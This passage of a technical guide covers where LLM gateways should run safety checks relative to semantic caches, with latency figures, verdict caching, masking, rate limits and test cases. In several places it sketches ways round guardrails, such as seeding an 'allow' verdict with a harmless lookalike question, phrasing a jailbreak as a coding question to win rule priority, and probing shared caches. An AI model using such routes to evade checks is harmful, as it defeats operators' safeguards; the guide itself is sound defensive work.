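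Running checks first doesn't change the number of model calls, so the model bill stays the same. It does require 43% more checks (1/0.7 = 1.43), because every request is checked instead of only the 70% that miss the cache.

### What does an output check on hits cost?

A 50 ms output check on hits adds another 15 ms to the mean and brings a single hit to 110 ms. (Misses go through the output check in every order, so the table leaves it out.)

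Rejected hits can add more latency than the check itself. Suppose 30% of requests hit the cache and a model answer takes 2,000 ms. If the check rejects 10% of hits and the gateway sends those requests to the model, mean latency rises by 0.3 × 0.1 × 2,000 = 60 ms. Stricter tests of whether a cached answer still fits reject far more hits. On one set of conversations about documents, Shah's GroundedCache reduced the share of requests answered from the cache from 29% to 12%, even when the documents had not changed. At the same 2,000 ms per answer, that would add 340 ms to the mean. Some of those rejections were correct, since unsafe reuse on the same dataset fell from 26–52% to 1–10%.

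Some output checks cannot run on a cache hit. *ADTGuard* (2026) monitors the model's internal activity as it generates text, adding about 2.3 ms per token. The model generates nothing on a hit, so an operator who relies on this kind of check needs a separate text classifier for cached answers.

### Are these figures realistic?

Published check times range from under a millisecond to several seconds. Traefik's *From Regex to GPU* (2026) gives the vendor's figures for several kinds of filter. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *98× Faster LLM Routing Without a Dedicated GPU*, timed the vLLM Semantic Router with three classifiers running together, for personal data, request subject and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). *Protect* (2025) describes a guard model that gives its verdict before its explanation, so the gateway can act without waiting for the explanation. Pal, Maddireddy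 and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, report on the checks Uber runs on its customer-facing assistants.

| Check | Time |
|---|---|
| Text patterns, Traefik | under 1 ms |
| Three classifiers, 500 tokens, on a GPU, Liu, He and colleagues | 22 ms |
| The same classifiers, 8,000 tokens, on a GPU | 127 ms |
| The same classifiers, 500 tokens, on an ordinary processor | 803 ms |
| Guard model, text, *Protect* | 65 ms (median) |
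| Uber's guard model, Pal and colleagues | 95 ms (median) |
| Presidio, a detector of personal data, Traefik | about 200 ms |

The tests used different hardware and prompts, so small differences between rows mean little. But 50 ms is a reasonable estimate for a classifier checking a short prompt on a GPU, and far too low for one checking a long prompt on a CPU.

Some checks also take much longer than is typical. One version of the embedding-based filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) had a median latency of 41 ms, but 1% of requests took 326 ms or more. Checks also slow down under load. For 512-token prompts, Liu, He and colleagues measured 19 ms per classifier with one request at a time, 77 ms with ten and 142 ms with twenty. An operator who moves the check in front of the cache should therefore add capacity for the extra checks, or every request may slow down, including cache misses.

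#### How often do caches hit?

The 30% hit rate is close to an estimate cited in *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (Atalar, Beyene and colleagues, 2026) that about 31% of ChatGPT users' queries are similar to earlier ones. But similar queries do not always have the same answer. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu, 2026) reports hit rates of 51–60% on two large sets of questions. Counting only the hits where a language model judged that the old answer would fully answer the new question, the rate fell to 1.1–2.2%. Many real caches should do better, because the study used a very loose similarity threshold and removed exact duplicates, which are the easiest hits.

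Hit rates also depend on the type of query. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) reports rates of 40–60% for code and common documentation, but 5–15% for conversation and specialised questions.

At a 2% hit rate, running the checks first adds only 1 ms to mean latency. The whole cache saves just 31 ms at that rate, or 11 ms if each lookup takes 30 ms, the figure *Category-Aware Semantic Caching* gives for a remote database. Whether the cache is worth running then matters much more than which stage runs first.

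*Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization* (Singh, 2026) describes a business analytics assistant in production that uses a small language model to reject irrelevant questions before looking for a stored answer. This filter checks relevance rather than safety, but the order is the same. The system returned stored answers to 23.1% of queries, in 2.1 seconds each, while a fresh answer took 16.4 seconds. The filter could account for at most 2.1 seconds of each hit, so running it first would reduce the time saved on a hit by at most 13%.

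Operators can replace all these figures with their own measurements. Apache APISIX recommends calculating the hit rate as hits divided by hits plus misses, counting bypassed requests separately, and measuring the saving by running the same workload with the cache on and off.

### Running the check and the lookup together

The gateway can recover some of the lost time by running the check and the cache lookup in parallel and holding any stored answer until the verdict arrives. It releases the answer if the verdict is "allow". If the verdict is "block" or the check itself fails, it discards the answer and refuses the request.

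A hit then takes as long as the slower of the two steps:

max(50, 10) = 50 ms.

The mean is 50 + 0.7 × 2,000 = 1,450 ms, only 5 ms more than with the lookup first.

NVIDIA applies the same idea to the model call in NeMo Guardrails, its open-source library of safety checks. According to NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation*, the input check and the model start together. If the check blocks the request before the model finishes, the library cancels the model call. If the model finishes first, the library holds the answer until the check is done. Every answer still goes through the output check.

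A gateway that did both would take 50 ms for a hit and 2,010 ms for a miss, a mean of 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 2,010 = 1,422 ms. That is faster than the ordinary lookup-first order, and every request still gets a verdict before its answer goes out. Some generation is wasted because the model also works on unsafe requests, which are 2% of the total in NVIDIA's example. The feature is experimental, does not cover streamed answers, and does not suit a check that must keep private data from an outside provider.

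Starting the lookup early has the same drawback if an outside service computes the embeddings. It also does not work with a check that masks personal data, because masking changes the text that the cache compares. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that checks that rewrite the input can give wrong results when they run in parallel. Checks that only allow or block do not have this problem, and a gateway can also run several of them at once. Traefik says three NVIDIA safety models take at least 180–350 ms when run one after another, but only as long as the slowest one when run in parallel.

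### Can the gateway reuse the verdict?

Another way to speed up hits is to store the check's verdict, as Cisco AI Defense does. NeMo Guardrails has an optional cache for this. NVIDIA's *Memory Model Cache* describes a separate cache for each of three guard models, which cover harmful content, off-topic requests and jailbreaks. Before calling a guard model, the library

1. collapses each run of spaces and line breaks in the prompt into one space
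2. hashes the result with SHA-256, so that the cache does not store the user's words
3. looks for that hash in the guard model's cache
4. returns the stored verdict if it finds one, and otherwise calls the guard model and stores the new verdict.

When a cache is full, the library removes the entry that it has used least often. NVIDIA's example allows 10,000 entries per guard model.

Suppose the response cache is exact, the verdict cache still holds every verdict needed, and a verdict lookup takes 1 ms. A hit then takes 11 ms instead of 60, and the mean latency is 1 + 10 + 0.7 × 2,050 = 1,446 ms. Nearly all the latency added by checking first disappears.

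An exact verdict cache helps much less when the response cache is semantic. In a test of 500 prompts, *SemanticALLI* (2026) found 194 semantic hits and no exact ones. An exact verdict cache would have missed on all 194, so the classifier would have run each time.

Running several servers also lowers the hit rate. Each copy of NeMo Guardrails keeps its verdicts in its own memory and loses them when it restarts. If a load balancer sends requests to four copies in turn, the guard model may check the same prompt four times. NVIDIA suggests sending identical requests to the same server, or changing the library so that all copies share one store.

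#### What must the verdict's key contain?

As with stored answers, the key for a stored verdict has to include everything the check depends on. This means the full text checked, the policy version and the user's policy class. A policy class is a group of users who share the same rules, such as "security team" or "customer".

The function documented in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.cache.utils* computes the cache key from the prompt alone, with no field for the policy version or the user's role. That is enough if the prompt sent to the guard model includes the current rules and the user's role. If it contains only the user's words, an engineer and a customer who ask the same question about unfixed flaws get the same verdict. Restarting the library clears old verdicts, but they remain if someone updates a guard model on another server without restarting the library.

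Collapsing whitespace is harmless for ordinary prose but less safe for text whose layout carries meaning. For example, a word drawn with rows of symbols gets the same cache key as those symbols written on one line.

#### Why is it dangerous to match verdicts by similarity?

"How can I tell if someone is tracking my phone?" is a reasonable question. "How can I track someone's phone so they can't tell?" uses many of the same words, but a company may want to block it. If a semantic verdict cache matched the two, it would reuse the first question's "allow" verdict for the second.

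A wrong hit in a verdict cache could be worse than one in a response cache, because the gateway sends the second question to the model, which may write the answer that the check should have prevented. A response cache would give the second person the harmless answer to the first question. An attacker could also ask the harmless question first to create the "allow" verdict.

Wrongly matching a new request to a previously blocked one does less harm if the gateway responds by running the full check, because the mistake then adds only the check's usual time. Similarity to a previously allowed request should never replace the check.

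Pal and colleagues considered a related design at Uber that compared each request with prepared examples of allowed and forbidden ones. They rated its accuracy low and found that it worked poorly on unfamiliar requests. A hybrid that used similarity only for very close matches and a language model for the rest did well, but they rejected it as too complex to maintain. The prepared examples also came from people and tools building a policy, whereas any user can add an entry to an automatic verdict cache.

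### When is a check too slow to run first?

In the table below, only the check changes, while the illustrative hit rate, lookup time and generation time stay the same. The 792 ms figure comes from *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which measured GuardReasoner-8B, a guard model that writes out its reasoning. The last row uses the 4.4 seconds that a language model judge took in *Similarity Is Not Validity*.

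| Check time | A hit, check first | Added to the mean | Share of the saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 11 ms | 0.3 ms | under 0.1% |
| 50 ms | 60 ms | 15 ms | 2.5% |
| 95 ms | 105 ms | 29 ms | 4.6% |
| 792 ms | 802 ms | 238 ms | 29% |
| 4,400 ms | 4,410 ms | 1,320 ms | 69% |

In every row, the check-first cache still saves 590 ms per request over no cache. But with an 800 ms check, hits no longer feel instant, and with a 4.4-second judge, a hit takes longer than the model takes to write an answer. At that point an operator has good reason to find a faster check, reuse exact verdicts, or look in the cache first for public answers that meet the conditions for trusting an old verdict.

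A faster check isn't necessarily less accurate. In *REALGUARD*'s tests on user requests, GuardReasoner-8B had an F1 score of 81.0. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B took 64 ms and scored 83.7 under the looser of its two labelling rules, but 76.5 under the stricter one. REALGUARD's own 8B model, which reasons internally without writing out the steps, scored 82.8 in 57 ms. Llama Guard 3-8B was the fastest of these at 29 ms, but scored only 68.8.

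Cutting the time further can make the checks less accurate. The smallest model that Pal and colleagues tried had a median time of 81 ms, 14 ms less than the one Uber chose, but it approved only 49–67% of legitimate requests, while Uber's model approved 99–100%. Uber's model let through 15% of a general set of attacks, compared with 7% for a slower model (150 ms).

Shortening the prompt before the check also saves time. Liu, He and colleagues cut 8,000-token prompts to about 512 tokens, which halved the router's total time from 127 to 62 ms. In a separate accuracy test on long prompts, shortening them raised detection of personal data from 78.5% to 92.4% but lowered detection of jailbreaks from 70.8% to 56.6%. They therefore recommend using the shortened text only to identify the prompt's subject and running the safety checks on the full prompt.

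A gateway can also screen requests with a fast filter and send only the uncertain ones to a slow judge. If a 50 ms filter passes 10% of requests to a 792 ms judge, the average check takes 50 + 0.1 × 792 = 129 ms, and checking first adds 39 ms to the mean instead of 238 ms. However, a harmful request that the filter confidently classifies as safe never reaches the judge, so operators should test the filter on the attacks they most need to stop.

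## What order should a gateway use?

An input check of about 50 ms reduces the time a cache saves by only a few per cent, so most gateways can reasonably check every request before looking in the cache. The sequence below suits a gateway that serves several tenants and handles some private data.

1. Authenticate the caller, then save the tenant, user, role and current policy version. The gateway may later replace the caller's token with its own.
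2. Authorise the caller for this route and model. Otherwise a hit could return an answer from a model that the caller may not use.
3. Count the request against a rate limit. Here the limit covers cache hits and protects the classifiers from floods of requests.
4. Run the input check and mask private values if necessary. A hit would skip a check that came later.
5. Compute the cache key from the checked request and the saved identity. Before this point, masking could still change the text.
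6. Search the caller's own partition. Other tenants' entries then have no effect on the result or on how long the search takes.
7. On a hit, confirm that the entry is still valid for this caller and policy. Permissions may have changed since the gateway stored the answer, and the key may be faulty.
8. On a miss, count the request against a second limit and call the model. This limit protects the most expensive component.
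9. Run the output check on the complete answer. The gateway can replay anything it stores, so the check has to come first.
10. Store the answer, then replace any placeholders with the caller's own values and deliver it. Storing first keeps one customer's details out of the next customer's answer.

In the pseudocode, a check returns ALLOW (with or without masking) or BLOCK. It returns UNKNOWN if it could not finish and the operator lets traffic through in that case.

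```
identity = authenticate(request)          # refuse if this fails
policy   = current_policy_version()       # read once
authorise(identity, request)              # refuse if this fails
count_request(identity)                   # first limit: hits and misses

verdict, prompt, originals = check_input(request, identity, policy)
if verdict is BLOCK: return refusal

scope = (tenant, role or user, model, settings, system prompt, policy)
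entry = lookup(scope, prompt)             # an error counts as a miss
if entry exists and still_valid(entry, identity, policy, prompt):
    log_hit(entry, identity, policy)
    return fill_in(entry.answer, originals)

count_model_call(identity)                # second limit: misses only
answer = generate(prompt)
result, answer = check_output(answer, prompt, identity, policy)
if result is BLOCK: return refusal
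if verdict is ALLOW and result is ALLOW and answer is complete:
    store(scope, prompt, answer, identity, policy, time)
return fill_in(answer, originals)
```

Some of these positions have better support than others. Netresearch's correction of nr-llm is a documented case for checking answers before storing them, and the LiteLLM flaw is one for identifying callers correctly. Partitions have experimental support from prefix caches, where Fahey found that customers of a shared gateway account could detect each other's prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe user partitions as a direct defence against planted answers, but add that near-identical entries would take up storage. API7 documents that cache hits skip its later checks, but the view that this order leaks more in practice rests on reasoning, as does the position of the first rate limit.

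### Which products come close to this order?

Kong runs plugins with higher priority numbers first. By default, the filter in Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard* has priority 775 and Kong's semantic cache has 765, so the filter runs before the cache lookup. Operators can override these defaults, according to Kong's *Plugin Ordering Reference*. An example chain in Traefik's *Using AI Middlewares with Messages API* also places two guards before the cache. Zuplo lets the operator choose the order, but its *AI Gateway Semantic Cache Policy* recommends putting guardrails before the cache when they must inspect every request.

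The vLLM Semantic Router runs its jailbreak and personal-data classifiers, then sends a refusal if the chosen rule requires one, and only then looks in the cache. After a miss, it looks for hallucinations in the answer before storing it. Liu and colleagues describe two features that could let a request avoid this protection:

- The router runs only the classifiers that some rule uses. If no rule mentions the jailbreak classifier, it never runs.
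- When a request matches several rules, the router normally applies only the one with the highest priority. Suppose a rule that caches coding questions has priority 200 and a rule that refuses jailbreaks has priority 100. A jailbreak phrased as a coding question matches both, so the coding rule wins and the cache may answer. Refusal rules therefore need the highest priority.

Authentication can also be missing without anyone noticing. In the system described in Zuplo's *AI Gateway Policy Chains*, an app without the authentication policy accepts requests from anyone who knows its address. The cache is partitioned by app, so a stranger would presumably receive the app's cached answers too. Even with authentication on, the gateway stores the result of each key check for 10 seconds by default, so a revoked key can keep working for that long.

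### Should masking come before or after the key?

Masking a request before computing its cache key protects private values but can make two customers' requests identical, as it did for Jane and Bob. A gateway can avoid harmful collisions by masking first and then adding to the key whatever the answer depends on.

| What the answer depends on | Example | What goes into the key |
|---|---|---|
| No private value | help with a forgotten password | the masked text |
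| Who is asking | "How much leave do I have left?" | the masked text and the user ID |
| The masked values | "Does Ana earn more than Ben?" | the masked text and a keyed hash of the values |

An ordinary hash would protect short values, such as phone numbers, poorly. Suppose the cache stores the hash of "My number is 07700 900123. Why can't I log in?" Someone who can read the cache and guess the wording could hash that sentence with every possible UK mobile number. There are about a billion, and a typical computer could try them all in minutes. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key, so an attacker without the key cannot test guesses.

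The cache entry should not contain the list that links each placeholder to its original value. Data443, a security vendor, keeps that list in the gateway's session state. Lin (2026), in *PII Redaction in an AI Gateway*, also recommends testing whether a retry or a switch to another model sends the masked request or the original. The same test is useful when the gateway rejects a cached answer and calls the model instead.

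### Where does the rate limit belong?

Microsoft recommends putting a rate limit immediately after the cache lookup, to protect the model if the cache becomes unavailable. Traefik's example chain also has its token limit after the cache, while Zuplo recommends counting requests before the lookup.

Microsoft's concern is greatest when a cache works well. If the cache answers a share h of requests, losing it multiplies the number of model calls by

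1 / (1 − h).

At a hit rate of 30%, the model gets 1.43 times its usual load. At 90%, it gets ten times as much.

However, a limit applied only after the lookup does not stop probing. Suppose a caller has used up the 10 calls and keeps sending guesses to a shared partition. The gateway still returns cached answers but refuses all other requests, so the caller can tell hits from misses without measuring response times. Refused guesses also leave no cache entries, so the caller can repeat them without creating false hits.

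A gateway can apply a generous limit to all requests before the cache lookup and a stricter limit to model calls after a miss. For a private assistant, it could also refuse every request from a caller who has used up the stricter limit, including those the cache could answer. Honest users would lose some cached answers for a minute, but a refusal would no longer reveal what the cache contains.

The first limit should also come before the input check. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* recommends running lightweight steps, including rate limiting, before resource-intensive classifiers. A limit also reduces how often someone can retry a borderline question that the check sometimes allows by mistake.

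Neither limit stops someone from confirming a single good guess. Fahey needed only one probe per trial, so partitions are still the main protection against probing.

### How much checking does a hit need?

On every cache hit, the gateway needs to at least compare the entry's stored details with the current caller, which adds almost no time. The software library Warlock.js keeps a separate scope for each session by default and compares the scope again before returning an answer. According to Warlock.js' *Attach middleware*, "the cache key alone never authorizes a read".

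Whether the gateway should do more depends on what has changed since it stored the answer.

| What has changed | What the gateway should do |
|---|---|
| Nothing the checks depend on | deliver the answer |
| The wording of the question | check whether the answer suits the new question |
| The output rules | run the new output check or treat the hit as a miss |
| The caller's access to documents | confirm access to every source or treat the hit as a miss |
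| A fact from a tool or database | fetch the current value before reusing the answer |

The first row applies only to exact hits. For the second, a gateway could use a method like SafeCache (Pan and colleagues) or LaCache (Liang and colleagues), both of which have experimental support. The other rows rest mainly on reasoning, although Shah's tests with changed documents support checking current facts.

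An operator might still run the full output check on every hit, because some classifiers can give different results for the same answer. Suppose a classifier flags a borderline answer 10% of the time, independently on each run, and the gateway deletes an entry as soon as it is flagged. After seven hits, the chance that the entry has been deleted is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. Rechecking won't catch an answer that the classifier always misses, and it adds the check's full running time to every hit.

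When a check rejects a cached answer, the gateway should delete the entry and call the model. Refusing the request would deny the user an answer because of a fault in the cache.

### Which answers may the gateway store?

A blocked request never reaches the store step, but a refusal from the model or its provider can reach it. Some providers label answers that their own filters have stopped, and Zuplo does not store these. According to Netresearch, nr-llm has a guardrail that turns the label into an explicit denial, and in the corrected order this guardrail runs before the storage layers can save anything. A refusal in the model's own words has no label, so the gateway needs a classifier to detect it.

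A cache outside the gateway might also store the gateway's refusals. The vLLM Semantic Router sends a refusal in the same format as a normal finished answer, which keeps client software working but means an application's own cache can't distinguish the two by format. The gateway can add the header `Cache-Control: no-store` to refusals. Kong's *AI Semantic Cache Policy* says Kong's cache can follow this instruction, but other caches may ignore it.

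Two people may also ask the same question before the first answer is ready. The vLLM Semantic Router records a pending entry before it calls the model, so the second request does not start another call. In any such design, the gateway should send nothing to the second person until the output check has finished. If the check blocks the answer or the model call fails, the gateway should process the second request separately.

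#### Streamed answers

A gateway cannot take back any part of an answer it has already sent, because the user may have read it and their software may have saved it or acted on it. To enforce a verdict on the whole answer, the gateway has to hold the text until the check finishes.

Products handle this differently. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, its guardrails treat streamed answers differently depending on which address the application calls. On the REST API, the user receives the full stream and the guardrails only log the result of checking the answer. On the gateway's own addresses, Cloudflare holds the answer, checks it and returns it in one piece. API7's Lakera plugin also withholds the text by default when it checks streamed answers in alert mode. API7 warns that the gateway may send small signals to keep the connection open meanwhile, so an active connection does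 not mean that the user is receiving text.

Checking one piece at a time gets text to the user sooner, but can miss content that spans two pieces. For example, if a 16-digit card number arrives in two halves, a rule that looks for 16 digits matches neither. The gateway should therefore check the assembled text before storing it, even if it has already checked and sent each piece.

The cached text must also be complete. Apache APISIX does not cache streams that are interrupted or that exceed the operator's time or size limit. However, a model that reaches its own length limit can stop mid-sentence and still send the normal end marker, so the gateway should check the stated reason for stopping as well as the marker.

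A cache hit is easier to check because the gateway already has the full text. It can check everything before sending the first word, which might take 50 ms instead of the several seconds a new answer needs. APISIX then sends the stored stream all at once.

### What should happen when a component fails?

A gateway can safely treat a broken cache as a miss, because the request then goes to the model and through the output check. Zuplo always handles cache failures this way, reasoning that "a cache miss is never unsafe". The operator still has to plan for the extra load on the model.

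Splunk recommends deciding before an outage what the gateway should do when a check breaks. It recommends that checks for personal data fail closed, blocking the request, and that minor checks, such as those for tone, fail open, letting it through. Cloudflare applies a similar rule automatically. If the operator has set any category to "block" and the classifier doesn't respond, Cloudflare blocks the request. If a category is only set to "flag", the request goes ahead without that check.

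Failing open should apply only to delivery, so the pseudocode requires two ALLOW verdicts before it stores anything.

| What fails | What the gateway should do | Store a new answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Cache lookup | treat it as a miss | yes, if both checks pass |
| Embedding service | use only the exact cache | in the exact cache, if both checks pass |
| Comparison of the caller with the entry | treat it as a miss | yes, if both checks pass |
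| Input or output check, failing closed | refuse | no |
| Input or output check, failing open | continue | no |
| Deletion of old entries | turn the cache off until the deletion succeeds | no |

Most of this table rests on reasoning, although Zuplo and API7 both document that their caches treat errors as misses.

When the input check is down, an operator may want to keep serving cached answers even though the check normally fails closed. This is reasonable only for an exact match on a public question that meets the conditions for trusting an old verdict.

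Lin points out that monitoring alone protects nothing, so a gateway in alert mode should not cache flagged answers. It may still deliver them if the operator accepts that risk.

### How do new rules reach old answers?

The simplest method is to put the policy version in the cache key. KoreShield, a security product, recommends this for cached scan results, with a key made from the account, the policy version and a hash of the content. The same pattern works for cached answers.

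Computing the version from the settings is safer than relying on somebody to increase a number. The settings should include every rule, threshold and classifier version, and whether each check is in alert or blocking mode. Switching a check from alert to blocking then makes answers cached in alert mode unreachable. A computed version still misses changes that the operator cannot see. For example, Cloudflare's guardrails use Llama Guard 3 8B, but the company says it may update the underlying model. Giving cached answers a limited lifetime is therefore useful even with a version in the key.

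A new version makes old entries unreachable but does not delete them. If an entry contains a secret, people with access to the storage can still read it, so the operator should purge the cache too.

#### Purging the cache

When a gateway runs on several servers, the operator should wait until every server has the new rules before purging the cache. Zuplo says changes to an app's policies take effect within about a minute. If the operator purges the cache during that minute, a server that still has the old rules could add entries afterwards. If the cache key includes a computed version, entries from the slower servers stay separate.

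Operators also need to confirm that a purge worked. Until version 3.12.0.0, Kong's deletion command could return an error after a successful deletion with one type of database, and could report success for a key that did not exist. Sending the old request again is a better test than reading the status code.

#### When one cache refills another

When a semantic hit in API7's gateway copies an old answer into the exact cache, the two lifetimes can add up. If the copy starts a new lifetime, the maximum age with the default settings is

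24 hours + 1 hour = 25 hours.

Even with the exact cache's lifetime cut to five minutes, an answer can still be kept for 24 hours and 5 minutes. To keep answers for no more than an hour, the operator could allow 55 minutes in the semantic cache and 5 in the exact one. A gateway could avoid the problem by copying the original storage time and policy version along with the answer.

The same mechanism can undo a partial purge. If the operator clears only the exact cache, the gateway answers the next identical question from the semantic cache and copies the old answer back into the exact cache.

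#### Checking old answers again

A new rule may affect only a few answers, and discarding every cached answer could be expensive. The gateway can instead store the policy version in each cache entry rather than in the key, and run the new output check when it next finds an entry with an older version. If the answer passes, the gateway updates the entry's version.

Checking 10,000 cached answers at 50 ms each takes about 8 minutes of classifier time, while generating them again at 2,000 ms each takes about 5.6 hours of model time. Checking the cached answers works for rules about the text of an answer, because the input check has already run on the new request. It does not work when the model has changed and might give a different answer.

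### What should the gateway log on a hit?

A useful log entry records enough to explain why the gateway reused the answer:

- the current tenant, role and user, and those stored with the entry
- the policy version now and when the gateway stored the answer
- the cache layer, entry identifier, similarity score and age
- the checks that ran on this request, with their verdicts
- the model that wrote the answer.

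API7's headers report the cache status, age and similarity. Kong's report the status, key, remaining lifetime and age, and Zuplo's report the status and similarity. None of these headers identifies the original caller or the policy version, so the operator has to record those separately.

The log should not contain the prompt or any value that the gateway masked. According to Lin, API7's AISIX gateway records only the names of the detectors that matched and the number of matches. An operator can then see that a request contained two email addresses without the log storing another copy of them.

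Headers that report cache hits also help people who probe the cache. APISIX sends them by default, but the operator can turn them off with `cache_headers`. On routes with private answers, it is safer to record cache hits only in the log.

### How can an operator test the order?

Each test that expects a miss also needs a control that produces a hit, because otherwise a cache that never works would pass. Tests may also need to pause between requests, since API7's gateway writes semantic entries in the background. The company's example waits one second before sending the second request. APISIX keeps separate entries for streaming and non-streaming requests, so the tests should cover both. Lin recommends testing with invented data rather than real customer records or working keys.

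The last column gives the main support for each test. "Reasoning" means the failure follows from how a gateway works, but no published case or experiment supports it.

| First step | Second step | Expected result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer asks about unfixed flaws and gets an answer. | A customer asks the same question. | a refusal, without a cache lookup | reasoning |
| Alder asks for its wage bill. | Birch asks the same question through the same application. | a miss and Birch's own figure | a practitioner's reports and vendors' warnings |
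| A harmless prompt passes the input check. | The operator tightens the threshold and sends it again. | a refusal | documented change at API7 |
| An answer names a supplier. | The operator bans the name and asks again. | an answer without the name | reasoning |
| The model repeats an invented access key. | The operator searches every cache layer for the key. | no match | documented case at Netresearch |
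| A customer asks about unfixed flaws and gets a refusal. | An engineer asks the same question. | a new answer | reasoning |
| A user disconnects halfway through a streamed answer. | The user asks again. | a miss and a complete answer | documented behaviour of APISIX |
| The output check flags a streamed answer at the end. | Another user asks the same question. | a miss | reasoning |
| A customer asks about ibuprofen with paracetamol. | Another asks about ibuprofen with warfarin. | a miss, or a check that rejects the old answer | experiments on semantic caches |
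| The output check fails open and the gateway delivers an answer. | The check recovers and the user asks again. | a miss and a checked answer | reasoning |
| The cache answers an allowed question. | The operator stops the cache and asks again. | a new answer that has passed both checks | documented behaviour of Zuplo and API7 |
| A caller uses up the first rate limit. | The caller sends one cached and one uncached question. | the same refusal for both | reasoning |
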